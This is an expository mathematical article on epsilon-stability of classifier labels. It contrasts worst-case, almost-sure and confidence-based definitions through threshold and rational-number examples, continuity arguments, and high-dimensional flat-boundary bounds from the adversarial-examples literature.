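# Epsilon-stability: when random perturbations almost never change a classifier's label

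## What it means for a classifier's label to be stable

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a finite list, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". Its label at a given input is epsilon-stable, in the probabilistic sense, if a random perturbation of the input of size at most epsilon changes the label with probability zero. Stability is defined separately for each input, and a stable label may be wrong, because the definition compares it only with the classifier's own labels for nearby inputs.

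Interest in label stability comes from adversarial examples, which are points near a clean (unperturbed) input, chosen by an attacker, that the classifier labels wrongly. Accurate image classifiers often have such points very close to most of their inputs, yet keep their labels under much larger random changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, describe these classifiers as deterministically unstable but probabilistically stable, and consider the combination dangerous because performance at test time looks excellent. How much we can learn about attacks from a random test depends on how many of the nearby points must keep the label and which label they must keep.

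### Balls, thresholds and measure zero

A classifier f takes a list of n numbers as input. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, n is 3,072. A perturbation s is another list of n numbers, added to the clean input x, and a norm measures its size. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Other common norms are the largest absolute value among the entries and the sum of their absolute values. The epsilon-ball around x is the set of all points at distance at most ε from x. When a point is drawn uniformly from the ball, the probability that it falls in a given region is that region's share of the ball's volume.

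Most of what follows is already visible with n = 1, where these norms agree and volume is just length. Take the threshold classifier

f(x) = 0 if x < 0, and f(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0.

Its decision boundary, where the label switches, is the single point 0, which gets the label 1. The margin, the distance from an input x to the boundary, is |x|. Sutton and colleagues also apply this rule to the first coordinate of high-dimensional inputs, and a decision tree uses a rule of this kind at every internal node. With ε = 1, the ball around x is the interval from x − 1 to x + 1.

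A set has measure zero if it has no volume. More exactly, for every δ > 0, one can cover the set with intervals (or boxes, in higher dimensions) whose total volume is below δ. A single point has measure zero because an interval of length δ/2 covers it. So does any set whose members can be listed in a sequence, because covering the k-th member with an interval of length δ/2^(k+1) gives a total length of at most δ/2. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives straight lines and circles as further examples, and treats the points on a decision boundary as a set of measure zero. A point drawn uniformly from the ball has probability zero of falling in such a set.

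A set can have measure zero and still contain infinitely many points in every interval, as the set of rational numbers does. Every finite number that a computer stores in the usual floating-point format is rational, so a set of measure zero can contain every input that an attacker could enter.

### Every perturbation, almost every perturbation, most perturbations

The strictest property, worst-case epsilon-stability, requires that f(x+s) = f(x) for every s in the epsilon-ball around zero. Almost-sure epsilon-stability allows exceptions of measure zero, so P(f(x+s) = f(x)) = 1 when s is uniform on the ball. Epsilon-stability with confidence υ (upsilon) requires only that P(f(x+s) = f(x)) ≥ υ for s drawn from a stated distribution on the ball.

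The threshold classifier with ε = 1 separates all three:

- At x = 1 the ball runs from 0 to 2. Every point in it has the label 1, including the endpoint 0, so the label is worst-case stable.
- At x = −1 the ball runs from −2 to 0. Every point has the label 0 except the endpoint 0, which has the label 1. The perturbation s = 1 changes the label and no other perturbation does. The label is almost-surely stable but not worst-case stable.
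- At x = −0.9 the ball runs from −1.9 to 0.1. The stretch from 0 to 0.1 has the label 1 and makes up 5% of the length, so the label is stable with confidence 0.95 under uniform noise and not almost-surely stable.

For an input at distance |x| ≤ ε from the threshold, the probability of a change under uniform noise is (ε − |x|)/(2ε).

Each property implies the next. If no perturbation in the ball changes the label, the probability that a random one does is zero. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes this point about the same probability, a measure taken from earlier work. If the label stays the same with probability 1, it does so with probability at least υ, for any υ. The inputs −1 and −0.9 show that neither implication holds in reverse.

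The step from almost-sure stability to stability with confidence υ works for uniform noise and any other noise distribution that has a density, but fails for one that puts positive probability on an exceptional point. Suppose that, at x = −1, the noise is s = 1 half the time and uniform otherwise. The label then changes with probability one half, although the classifier and the ball are the same as before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove a related result for correct labels instead of unchanged ones. They show that the lowest probability of a correct label over all noise distributions on the ball, including those concentrated on a single point, equals the worst-case score, because noise that always picks the same bad point is equivalent to an attacker.

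The exception at x = −1 arises only from how the classifier treats a tie. Software that checks worst-case stability has to account for such ties. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) studies decision trees whose nodes send an input left if its value is at most the threshold and right if it is larger. In the paper's formula for the smallest successful attack, an input above the threshold only has to reach it, while an input below has to pass it by a tiny amount. Testing with random perturbations would never reveal this difference.

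Relabelling the tie does not help, because no label for 0 suits both inputs. If 0 gets the label 0, the input −1 becomes worst-case stable, but the ball around 1 then contains an exception. Open balls avoid this problem because they leave out the points at distance exactly ε, so neither ball contains 0. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) proves a general lemma of this kind. Under a technical assumption, one can alter any two-label classifier on a set of measure zero so that "all" and "almost all" agree on the ball around every data point. The proof relies on the balls being open.

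### Other uses of the word "stable"

Authors do not agree on what "epsilon-stable" means without a qualifier. Sutton and colleagues use it for the worst-case property (their Definition 21) and add "with confidence υ" for the random one (Definition 22). Almost-sure stability is Definition 22 with υ = 1 and uniform noise. A reader who assumes the probabilistic meaning of "epsilon-stable" in their paper will therefore mistake a strong claim for a weaker one. Calzavara and colleagues also use "stable" for the worst case, but they replace the ball with the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.

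*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) uses the word in yet another sense. It calls a classifier stable if every point of the input space has some neighbourhood, however small, on which the label does not change. No classifier that uses two labels is stable in this sense on a connected space such as the line. The threshold classifier fails at 0 because points with the other label lie arbitrarily close to it, but it is stable at every input far from 0. The definition covers the whole space, so failing it does not imply that the label is unstable at a particular input.

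*Persistent Classification* (2024) defines (γ, σ)-stability, which requires the label to stay the same with probability at least γ under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of size σ, where γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the chance that it changes the threshold classifier's label is never zero. At x = −1 with σ = 0.5, the chance is about 2.3%. Any input off the decision boundary meets any γ below 1 once σ is small enough.

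In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), ε is the tolerated probability that uniform noise changes the label. It can be mistaken for the noise radius, which is the quantity to be worked out.

### Two readings of "almost never"

The phrase "a random perturbation almost never changes the label" can mean that the probability of a change is exactly zero, or that it is positive but very small. For example, the probability is zero at x = −1 and 0.0005 at x = −0.999.

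Someone who tests by sampling will eventually see a label change at x = −0.999, where about one uniform draw in 2,000 causes one, but no number of draws will produce a change at x = −1. An attacker who knows the threshold can change the label at both inputs by choosing s = 1. Reducing the probability of a change from very small to zero therefore improves the guarantee against random noise, but not against an attacker who can compute which perturbation to use. A finite test also cannot establish that the probability is zero. If the true probability were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 draws would still show no change about one time in twenty.

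Engineers usually want the small-but-positive reading. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation lies below a threshold. They integrate over the ball to find how much of it is occupied by points where some other class scores at least as high as the reference class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes the tolerance in its definition as ρ, the share of perturbations on which the classifier may fail. Setting ρ = 0 gives the probability-zero reading.

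Webb and colleagues equate an integral of exactly zero with the classical notion of a formally verifiable network, which is nearly right. Formal verification requires that no counterexample exist, and there is one at x = −1 even though the integral is zero. But the two notions nearly agree for a network whose class scores vary continuously. If another class scores strictly higher at some point of the ball, continuity means it also scores higher throughout a small region around that point, and the part of this region inside the ball has positive volume. So if the integral is zero, any counterexamples must be exact ties. Other kinds of isolated exceptions require discontinuous scores or a special rule.

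Their method's output also does not distinguish between the two readings. The method estimates the probability of a rare event by working through a series of progressively rarer ones, which would never end if the true probability were zero. Webb and colleagues therefore set a smallest probability of interest. When the running estimate falls below that cut-off, the method stops and returns zero, so a reported zero means that the estimated probability is below the cut-off.

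### Which label to compare with

So far the standard of comparison has been f(x), the predicted clean label. Many papers use the fixed true label instead: y, the correct label of the clean input, held constant for every point of the ball. (Whether the correct label really is constant there is a separate difficulty.) The two probability-zero conditions look almost identical:

P(f(x+s) ≠ f(x)) = 0

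P(f(x+s) ≠ y) = 0

Keeping the label f(x) under perturbation and giving the correct label y are the same condition when f(x) = y. When f(x) ≠ y, the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to at most 1, because no point can have both labels. For example, the classifier gives the label 0 throughout the ball with ε = 1 around x = −2, which runs from −3 to −1. If the correct label is y = 1, perturbation never changes the classifier's label, but that label is always wrong. With only two labels, a wrong label that is stable with confidence 0.95 leaves at most 5% of perturbed inputs correct. Stability at such an input is a defect, because increasing it leaves fewer perturbed inputs correctly labeled.

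In the worst case, the true-label condition guarantees that the clean input is labeled correctly, because the ball includes s = 0. If every point in the ball has the label y, then f(x) = y, and the label is worst-case stable. Calzavara and colleagues define their terms accordingly, calling a classifier robust at an input if it is both stable and correct there. They require correctness because a classifier that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere but useless.

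If the label must be correct for almost every perturbation instead of every one, the clean input can still be mislabelled among correctly labelled neighbours, because the perturbation s = 0 is a single point and has probability zero. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that the probabilistic definition does not emphasise a correct prediction at the original input. They also ask whether a misclassified input should count as an adversarial point for a correctly classified neighbour. A classifier with a special rule for one point can produce such an isolated error, but the threshold classifier cannot, because at least half of any ball lies on the same side of the threshold as its centre.

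Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, names the two comparisons. "Prediction-change" robustness compares the label after perturbation with the classifier's own label for the clean input, while "corrupted-instance" robustness compares it with the clean input's true label. Liu complains that the literature often confuses these definitions, and that some claims appear contradictory only because of this confusion.

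Papers differ on whether a stable label must match the classifier's own prediction at the clean input or the true class, and some blur the two. Webb and colleagues use the class that the network scores highest at the clean input, but call it the "true output". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits them with the framework but measures the margin against the true class. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that f(x′) = f(x) for a random x′ near x. Wang and colleagues, including Zhao, put the true label y in the formula but describe the result as the probability that the prediction stays the same. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) do the same in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*.

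The slip makes no difference where the classifier labels the clean input correctly. But at x = −2 with y = 1, Zhao's formula gives a score of 1 and Wang and colleagues' formula gives 0. The slip also affects averages over a test set. ResNet-18, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, labels 90.68% of clean images correctly. If its labels never changed under noise, it would average 100% by the verbal description and 90.68% by Wang and colleagues' formula.

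### The four combinations

The choice of label and the choice between "almost every" and "every" are independent, so there are four conditions. Each cell below gives an input where the threshold classifier meets the condition with ε = 1.

| The nearby points must have | For almost every perturbation | For every perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| the predicted clean label, f(x) | x = −1, y = 1. The label is 0 everywhere in the ball except at the point 0, and 0 is the wrong label. | x = −2, y = 1. The label is 0 throughout the ball, and wrong throughout. |
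| the fixed true label, y | x = −1, y = 0. The label is correct everywhere in the ball except at the point 0. | x = −2, y = 0. The label is correct throughout the ball. |

Only the condition in the bottom right cell rules out adversarial examples in the ball. At x = −1 with y = 0, uniform noise causes an error with probability zero, but an attacker can still cause one by adding exactly 1. In both top cells, the label satisfies the stability condition, but the classifier is already wrong at the clean input, so an attacker doesn't need to perturb it to get an error.

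## A classifier that is wrong only on a set of measure zero

The threshold classifier had at most one exceptional point in a ball, but a set of measure zero can be much larger. An early guess was that adversarial examples form such a set, spread through the whole input space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that perturbations too small to see could make accurate image classifiers fail. They suggested that these failures have extremely low probability, so a test set rarely or never contains one, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to virtually every test image. A set is dense if every ball, however small, contains a member of it.

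The rational numbers are dense and have measure zero, so the analogy, taken literally, describes a classifier whose labels are almost-surely stable at nearly every input but not worst-case stable anywhere.

### Right on irrational numbers, wrong on rational ones

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that fits the analogy exactly. The task is to label positive numbers + and negative numbers −. The classifier labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. Zero is neither positive nor negative, so we arbitrarily label it +, which doesn't affect any of the probabilities below.

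If the clean inputs come from a distribution with a density, such as the bell curve, the classifier is right with probability 1, because the rational numbers have total length zero. Tanay and Griffin instead cite the fact that there are infinitely more irrational numbers than rational ones. That isn't quite enough, since a line in the plane has infinitely many more points than the rational numbers do and still has no area.

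At x = √2 (about 1.41421) with ε = 1, the ball runs from about 0.414 to 2.414, and every irrational number in it has the label +. A uniform draw is irrational with probability 1, so f(x+s) = f(x) with probability 1. The same holds at any irrational x for any ε below |x|, because the ball then excludes zero. The label is also correct, so the classifier still meets the condition if the fixed true label replaces f(x).

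An attacker can change the label of √2 by cutting off its decimals. The numbers 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and 1.4142 are all rational, so they have the label −, and their distances from √2 are about 0.014, 0.004, 0.0002 and 0.00001. Keeping k decimals gives an adversarial example at a distance below 10^(−k). Worst-case stability therefore fails for every ε above zero, and the margin is zero. Both labels occur in every interval, so every point of the line is on the decision boundary, which has positive measure even though the set of errors has measure zero.

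The ordinary threshold classifier, with + for x ≥ 0 and − otherwise, agrees with this one at every irrational number. Under uniform noise, the two therefore have the same probability of changing label at every irrational input, even when the noise can cross zero. At x = √2 with ε = 2, that probability is (ε − |x|)/(2ε), or about 0.146 for each. Sampling exact uniform noise around irrational inputs therefore cannot distinguish them, even though the threshold classifier has no adversarial example closer to x than |x| and this one has them arbitrarily close.

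### When the clean input is itself rational

At x = 1.5 the predicted clean label is −, which is wrong. With ε = 1 the ball runs from 0.5 to 2.5, where almost every point has the label +. So

P(f(x+s) = f(x)) = 0 and P(f(x+s) = y) = 1.

The predicted clean label is as unstable as a label can be, while a test against the fixed true label gives a perfect score.

This case matters more than its probability suggests because floating-point numbers are rational, so a computer running this classifier would mislabel every input except zero. Because random draws in a software test are also rational, a tester who compared the predicted labels with the true ones would find the fault at the first draw. The errors would be hard to find this way only if the tester could draw exact real numbers. Comparing the predictions with the classifier's label for the clean input would reveal nothing, because the classifier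 mislabels the neighbours in the same way.

### Why a network with continuous scores cannot do this

Tanay and Griffin raise an objection to their own example by asking why a deep network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks but gave no detailed mechanism.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the analogy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and moved an input steadily along one direction, chosen from the gradient of the training loss. The class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches. They also pointed out that different models often fail on the same adversarial example. When their network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an example built to fool the network, the two chose the same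 wrong class 84.6% of the time. Such agreement would be surprising if errors occurred only at very precise locations.

This is good evidence against fine pockets, but an unbroken stretch of a line still has zero volume in a 784-dimensional pixel space. Continuity implies that the stretch lies inside a solid region.

A typical network outputs the class with the highest score. Matrix multiplication, convolution, max pooling and the usual activation functions are continuous, so the score g_k(x) of each class k is too. Exact ties are then the only possible exceptions to an almost-surely stable label, because any other exception comes with a region of positive volume. One can work out a minimum for the share of the ball that such a region fills:

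1. Suppose that the label at x is a and that at some point z of the ε-ball another class b scores strictly higher than a. Let h = g_b − g_a, so that h(z) > 0.
2. Since h is continuous, there is a distance r > 0 such that h stays above zero at every point within r of z. None of these points has the label a.
3. Let t be half the smaller of r and ε. Move from z a distance t straight towards x, stopping at x if it is nearer than that. The ball of radius t around the place reached lies inside the ε-ball around x and also within distance r of z.
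4. In n dimensions this smaller ball fills a share (t/ε)^n of the ε-ball. Uniform noise therefore changes the label with at least this probability, which is above zero.

The argument works in any norm. Finding a value for r requires a limit on how fast h can change. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, any r below h(z)/L will do. Szegedy and colleagues bound this rate layer by layer, in the same paper as the analogy. The guaranteed share is positive but can be too small for anyone to observe. With n = 3,072 and r = ε, it is 2^(−3,072), or about 10^(−925).

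Ties between scores can create exceptions. Let the score for + be |x|, which a network can compute with two standard units as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Let the score for − be 0, with ties going to −. The label is then + everywhere except at 0. At x = 0.5 with ε = 1, the classifier is almost-surely stable, but an attacker can still change the label by moving the input to exactly 0. The scores are equal there, so giving ties to + removes the exception. If a label counts as changed only when another class scores strictly higher, almost-sure and worst-case stability are the same property for such a network.

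Breaking ties cannot reproduce the rational-number classifier either. Both of its labels occur in every interval, so each score would have to be at least as high as the other at points arbitrarily close to any given number. By continuity, the two scores would be equal everywhere, and the tie-breaking rule would have to check whether the input is rational. The usual rule, which picks the tied class listed first, would give every number the same label.

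Most real adversarial examples are not ties. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, and it mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a tie no class can have a confidence above 50%, so at most about 5% of these errors can be ties. Each of the other errors lies in a region of positive volume where the label is wrong. So if the clean image was labelled correctly, that label was not almost-surely stable, however rarely random noise would have changed it.

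Decision trees have jumps, so the proof does not apply to them, but they cannot have isolated errors either. In the convention Calzavara and colleagues use, a value equal to the threshold goes left. Each leaf therefore covers a box in which every feature is above any lower limit and at most any upper limit, and every nonempty box of this kind has positive volume. If a point strictly inside the ball has a different label, so does a part of its box that lies inside the ball and has positive volume. Exceptions of measure zero can occur only on the surface of the ball, like the tie at distance exactly ε from the threshold.

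### When there are only finitely many inputs

Each pixel value in a stored image usually has 256 levels, so there are 256^3,072 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels. Because this set is finite, it has zero volume in the space of real-valued inputs. A guarantee for almost every real-valued perturbation could therefore fail at every stored image, as it does for the rational-number classifier. For a network with continuous scores, the guarantee carries over to stored images, except where scores tie.

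Noise can also be added directly to the stored images. Suppose that it changes each pixel value by −1, 0 or +1 level, with all combinations equally likely, and that no value is at the end of its range. There are 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, possible results, so a single bad image has probability of about 10^(−1,466), which is not zero. If a distribution gives every allowed input positive probability, the label changes with probability zero only when no allowed perturbation changes it. Almost-sure and worst-case stability are then the same for every classifier, continuous or not. No sampling test could confirm either, because it would practically never draw the one bad image.

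Rounding connects the two settings. Adding uniform noise between −1.5 and 1.5 levels to each pixel value and rounding to the nearest level again makes the three outcomes equally likely. Each stored image represents a small cube of real-valued inputs, so an exception at a single stored image takes up a cube instead of a point.

The grid also sets a minimum size for a useful attack. If ε is less than one level, the ball contains no stored image except the clean one, and every label is trivially stable. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should ignore perturbations smaller than the precision of its inputs, since the sensor or the file format discards them. In their best-known example, which is just above this limit, they changed a network's label for a photograph with a perturbation whose size in each pixel value corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

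Text is discrete. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so a "ball" is the set of texts within a given number of edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists two ways to count edits: Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, and Levenshtein distance, which also allows insertions and deletions. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 999,980 variants that differ in one position. If exactly one of them changes the label, a uniformly random substitution finds it about once in a million tries, but one could check every variant. With two substitutions there are about 475 billion variants, and checking them all would take a lot of computation.

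Maloyan's robustness score for discrete outputs measures the share of texts whose label stays the same under every perturbation in a small neighbourhood. Maloyan describes it as the expected probability that the model keeps its decision under small perturbations, but the formula takes the worst case over the neighbourhood, so each text scores either 1 or 0 and the only averaging is over texts.

A second measure in the thesis is a vulnerability index, the probability of an undesirable output when both the text and the attack are random. The index can be zero even when a harmful edit exists, because the chosen distributions may give that edit probability zero. For example, if the attacks come from a fixed list, any edit that the list never produces has probability zero. Maloyan proves that the index is at most 1 minus the robustness score, provided that the attacks stay within the neighbourhood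 and the model produces no undesirable output on clean texts. This is only an upper bound on the index, so a low index does not establish a high robustness score.

### Whether the risk of an attack has a well-defined value

Researchers usually average over clean inputs as well. The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random clean input has some point within distance ε that the classifier labels differently from the input's true label. With two labels, let A be the set of points that the classifier labels 1. A clean input whose true label is 0 is vulnerable if it lies in the ε-expansion of A, which is the union of all closed ε-balls around points of A. For the rational-number classifier, A consists of the positive irrational numbers, the negative rational numbers and zero. The ε-expansions of A and its complement are both the whole line, so the adversarial risk is 1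 for every ε above zero, although the error rate without an attack is 0.

For stranger classifiers, the risk may be undefined. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. An ε-expansion is in general an uncountable union, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that the ε-expansion of a Borel set need not be Borel. This can happen only in two or more dimensions. On the line, a union of intervals of length 2ε differs from an open set by at most countably many endpoints and is therefore Borel.

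Pydi and Jog write that neglecting measurability has led to incorrect proofs. In *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) correct an error in their earlier paper about the measurability of expanded sets in arbitrary metric spaces.

There are several ways out:

- **Use open balls.** A union of open balls is open and therefore Borel. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* avoids the problem in this way.
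- **Allow more sets.** Pydi and Jog prove that the ε-expansion of a Borel set is always universally measurable, which means that every probability distribution assigns it a value once one extends the distribution in the standard way. Awasthi and colleagues also work with this larger collection.
- **Use Lebesgue measurable sets**, the sets that have a well-defined volume. For inputs that are lists of n numbers, Pydi and Jog compare the points at distance less than ε from A with those at distance at most ε. The two sets differ only by a set of zero volume, and the ε-expansion lies between them, so it has a well-defined volume too.

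The last result also shows when the choice of definition affects the risk. Let A be the numbers above 0 and up to 1. A perturbation of size at most ε cannot move an input at −ε into A, because it can move the input only as far as 0, which is not in A. But the input's distance from A, the greatest lower bound of its distances to points of A, is exactly ε. A definition based on "distance at most ε" therefore counts the input as vulnerable, while one based on actual perturbations does not. The two definitions give different risks if a positive share of the data sits exactly at −ε, but the same risk if the data have a density, because such borderline inputs then have probability zero.

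These problems don't arise for a network with two classes and continuous scores. The region where one class scores strictly higher is open and its complement is closed, so the risk is well defined in both cases.

### Risk that ignores sets of measure zero

If the risk is defined by a supremum, a clean input counts as an error when any point in the ε-ball around it is misclassified. If the essential supremum is used instead, the misclassified points must have positive measure. For the rational-number classifier, with clean inputs farther than ε from zero, the supremum gives a risk of 1 and the essential supremum gives 0. The essential supremum also serves as a training objective.

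*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* includes a lemma, proved constructively, that relabelling a set of measure zero can remove such gaps and make "all" and "almost all" agree around every data point. If the open ball around a data point has the label 1 almost everywhere, the construction gives the label 1 to the whole ball. It does the same for the label 0 and leaves all other points unchanged. These steps never conflict, because if a point lay in a ball of each kind, a small ball around it would lie in both, and almost every point in that small ball would need both labels. When the data are spread over the whole line, applying this construction to the rational-number classifier relabels every rational number except zero and produces the ordinary threshold classifier.

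The lowest risk that any classifier can reach is therefore the same under both definitions, since the repaired classifier's risk under the supremum is as low as the original's risk under the essential supremum. An unrepaired classifier can have a risk of 0 under the essential supremum and 1 under the supremum.

All this depends on which measure defines the null sets. The lemma requires one that covers the balls around the data, such as the data distribution plus a bell curve over the whole space. The paper gives an example where the data distribution alone fails. Suppose half the data is at −1 with label 0, half is at 1 with label 1, and ε is between 1 and 2. The two balls overlap, and any label given to a point in the overlap is wrong for one of the two inputs, so every classifier has a supremum risk of at least one half. But the data distribution gives probability zero to everything except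 −1 and 1, so an essential supremum based on it ignores the overlap, and a classifier with a threshold at 0 has zero risk.

The suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues has the same ambiguity. "Never observed in the test set" refers to the data distribution, while the comparison with the rational numbers is about volume. Errors can be absent from the data and still fill a large share of the space. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, report that their digit classifier is correct only in a thin region around the data, and that most of the space consists of adversarial examples and meaningless images that it confidently assigns to some class.

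## Flat decision boundaries in many dimensions

If a network has continuous scores and the ball contains an adversarial example that is not a tie, uniform noise has a nonzero probability of changing the label. That probability depends on the shape of the decision boundary. The simplest shape is a plane, which is the boundary of a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Sutton and colleagues start from a flat boundary to explain how nearly all random noise can leave a label unchanged while a much shorter, chosen perturbation changes it. In their notation, ε is the distance from the clean input to the boundary and δ is the radius of the noise ball, so the question is whether the label is δ-stable.

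### How much of the ball lies beyond the boundary

Let ν be the direction of length 1 that points from the clean input x straight at the boundary. A perturbation s changes the label if it goes at least ε in that direction, that is, if s·ν ≥ ε. When δ > ε, these perturbations fill a cap of the noise ball. The bound on the cap's volume takes three steps:

1. Measure how far a perturbation in the cap is from εν, the perturbation that leads straight to the nearest boundary point. The squared distance is |s|² − 2ε(s·ν) + ε². Since |s| ≤ δ and s·ν ≥ ε, this is at most δ² − ε².
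2. The cap therefore fits inside a ball of radius √(δ² − ε²) centred on the boundary. It also lies entirely on the far side, so it fits inside half of that ball.
3. Volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius. Dividing the half-ball's volume by that of the noise ball gives

P(f(x+s) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This is Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 1. The table compares it with the cap's actual share of the ball.

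| Noise radius | n = 3, actual | n = 3, bound | n = 3,072, actual | n = 3,072, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 2ε | 0.156 | 0.325 | 1.5 × 10^(−194) | 6 × 10^(−193) |
| δ = 10ε | 0.425 | 0.493 | 1.4 × 10^(−8) | 1 × 10^(−7) |

The squared length of a perturbation is the sum of its n squared components, so when n is large, each component of a random perturbation of length δ is typically only about δ/√n. For n = 3,072, this is 0.018δ. If δ = 10ε, the component towards the boundary must be 0.1δ to reach it, which is 5.5 times the typical size. If δ = 2ε, it must be 28 times the typical size. An attacker who knows ν puts the whole perturbation along ν.

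None of these probabilities is zero, so the label is not almost-surely δ-stable for any δ > ε, whatever the dimension. At δ = ε the only exception is a single point, as for the threshold classifier at x = −1, so the largest radius of almost-sure stability for a flat boundary is exactly the margin. A proof that the probability of a label change is zero at radius δ would rule out any change at a distance below δ, but a proof that it is below 10^(−100) would not rule out a change at distance δ/2, as the top row of the table shows.

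At δ = 10ε, a tester would need an average of about 70 million draws to see one label change. Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding or defending against attacks by sampling takes exponentially many draws, and they extend the criticism to noise-based certification methods. They hold the ratio δ/ε fixed as n grows, but a tester can use longer noise. At δ = √n·ε, or 55ε here, about one draw in six changes the label. If the boundary is flat out to that distance, the tester can also calculate ε from the observed frequency of changes.

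### Noise of fixed length and noise of fixed strength per pixel

Sutton and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on using a uniform ball, because the length of Gaussian noise or uniform noise on a cube also barely varies between samples in high dimensions. That is true, but the typical length grows with the dimension n. If the components of the noise are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the length is about σ√n.

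When Gaussian noise has a fixed size σ in each component, the probability of a label change does not depend on the dimension. The component in the direction ν is Gaussian with size σ, so the label changes with probability Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. With σ = 0.5, the threshold classifier's label at x = −1 has a 2.3% chance of changing, and so does the label of a point at distance 1 from a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions. The probability declines exponentially with the dimension n only when the total length of the noise stays fixed, so that each component shrinks as 1/√n. Sutton and colleagues warn similarly about perturbations whose largest change to any one component is fixed, since their Euclidean length also grows as √n.

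Comparisons between random noise and attacks depend on the norm used to measure them. When an attack is concentrated in a few pixels, noise that changes every pixel by as much as the attack changes those few usually has a much larger Euclidean norm.

### The √n gap

One can also fix a tolerated probability of a label change and find the largest noise radius that stays within it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* does this for linear classifiers, drawing noise from the surface of the ball instead of the whole ball, which makes almost no difference in high dimensions. For a tolerated probability below 1/12, the largest radius is the distance to the boundary multiplied by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 3,072 and a tolerance of 1%, the paper's bounds put this factor between 17 and 38, and a normal approximation gives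 about 24.

When the tolerated probability is zero, the factor is exactly 1, and robustness to random noise is the same as robustness to attack. Most of the gap between them appears as soon as the tolerance rises above zero. A tolerance of one in a million already permits a radius of about 12ε, and raising it ten-thousandfold, to 1%, only doubles that radius.

The paper's running example shows how a classifier can benefit from this gap without having learned much. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical-line images and darker by the same constant amount in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels labels every image correctly while ignoring the direction of the line. The paper sets the brightness so that every image lies 0.1 from this classifier's boundary, whatever the number of pixels.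 For images of four pixels, a quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line has a distance of about 0.71 to its boundary. With 2,500 pixels, random noise can be at least 15 times as long as the linear classifier's 0.1 distance and still change its label in no more than 1% of draws. The linear classifier would therefore score well on a test with random noise in high dimensions, although an attacker can reverse the feature it relies on with a barely visible change in brightness.

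*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) covers the cases between random noise and a full attack. The attacker picks the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. If the boundary is flat, the perturbation needs a length of about √(n/m)·ε to change the label. When m = n, the attacker is unrestricted and the length is ε. When m = 1, the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and the median length needed in 3,072 dimensions is about 82ε. If m is 1% of n, the length falls to about 10ε, which may still be too small to notice in an image.

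### Two overlapping balls of data

Theorem 1 concerns a single input at a given distance from the decision boundary and does not establish whether typical inputs of an accurate classifier are close to it. Sutton and colleagues address this with a model in which each class's inputs come from a ball of radius 1, centred on the first axis at −ε for class 0 and +ε for class 1. The classifier thresholds the first coordinate. When ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely, so one would expect this rule to do little better than chance.

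A flat decision boundary works very well in high dimensions. The first coordinate of a random point in a ball of radius 1 typically has size only 1/√n, although it can be as large as 1. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, nearly every input's first coordinate differs from its ball centre's by at most a few hundredths, so the input lies on the correct side of the boundary, about 0.05 away.

The theorems formalize this for any data density that is at most A times the uniform density. When A = 1, the data is uniform.

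- Theorem 4: the classifier labels a random clean input correctly with probability at least 1 − ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- Theorem 5: some perturbation of length at most δ produces a wrong label with probability at least 1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
- Theorem 6: a uniformly random perturbation from the ball of radius δ produces a wrong label with probability at most A(1 − (ε/(1+δ))²)^(n/2).

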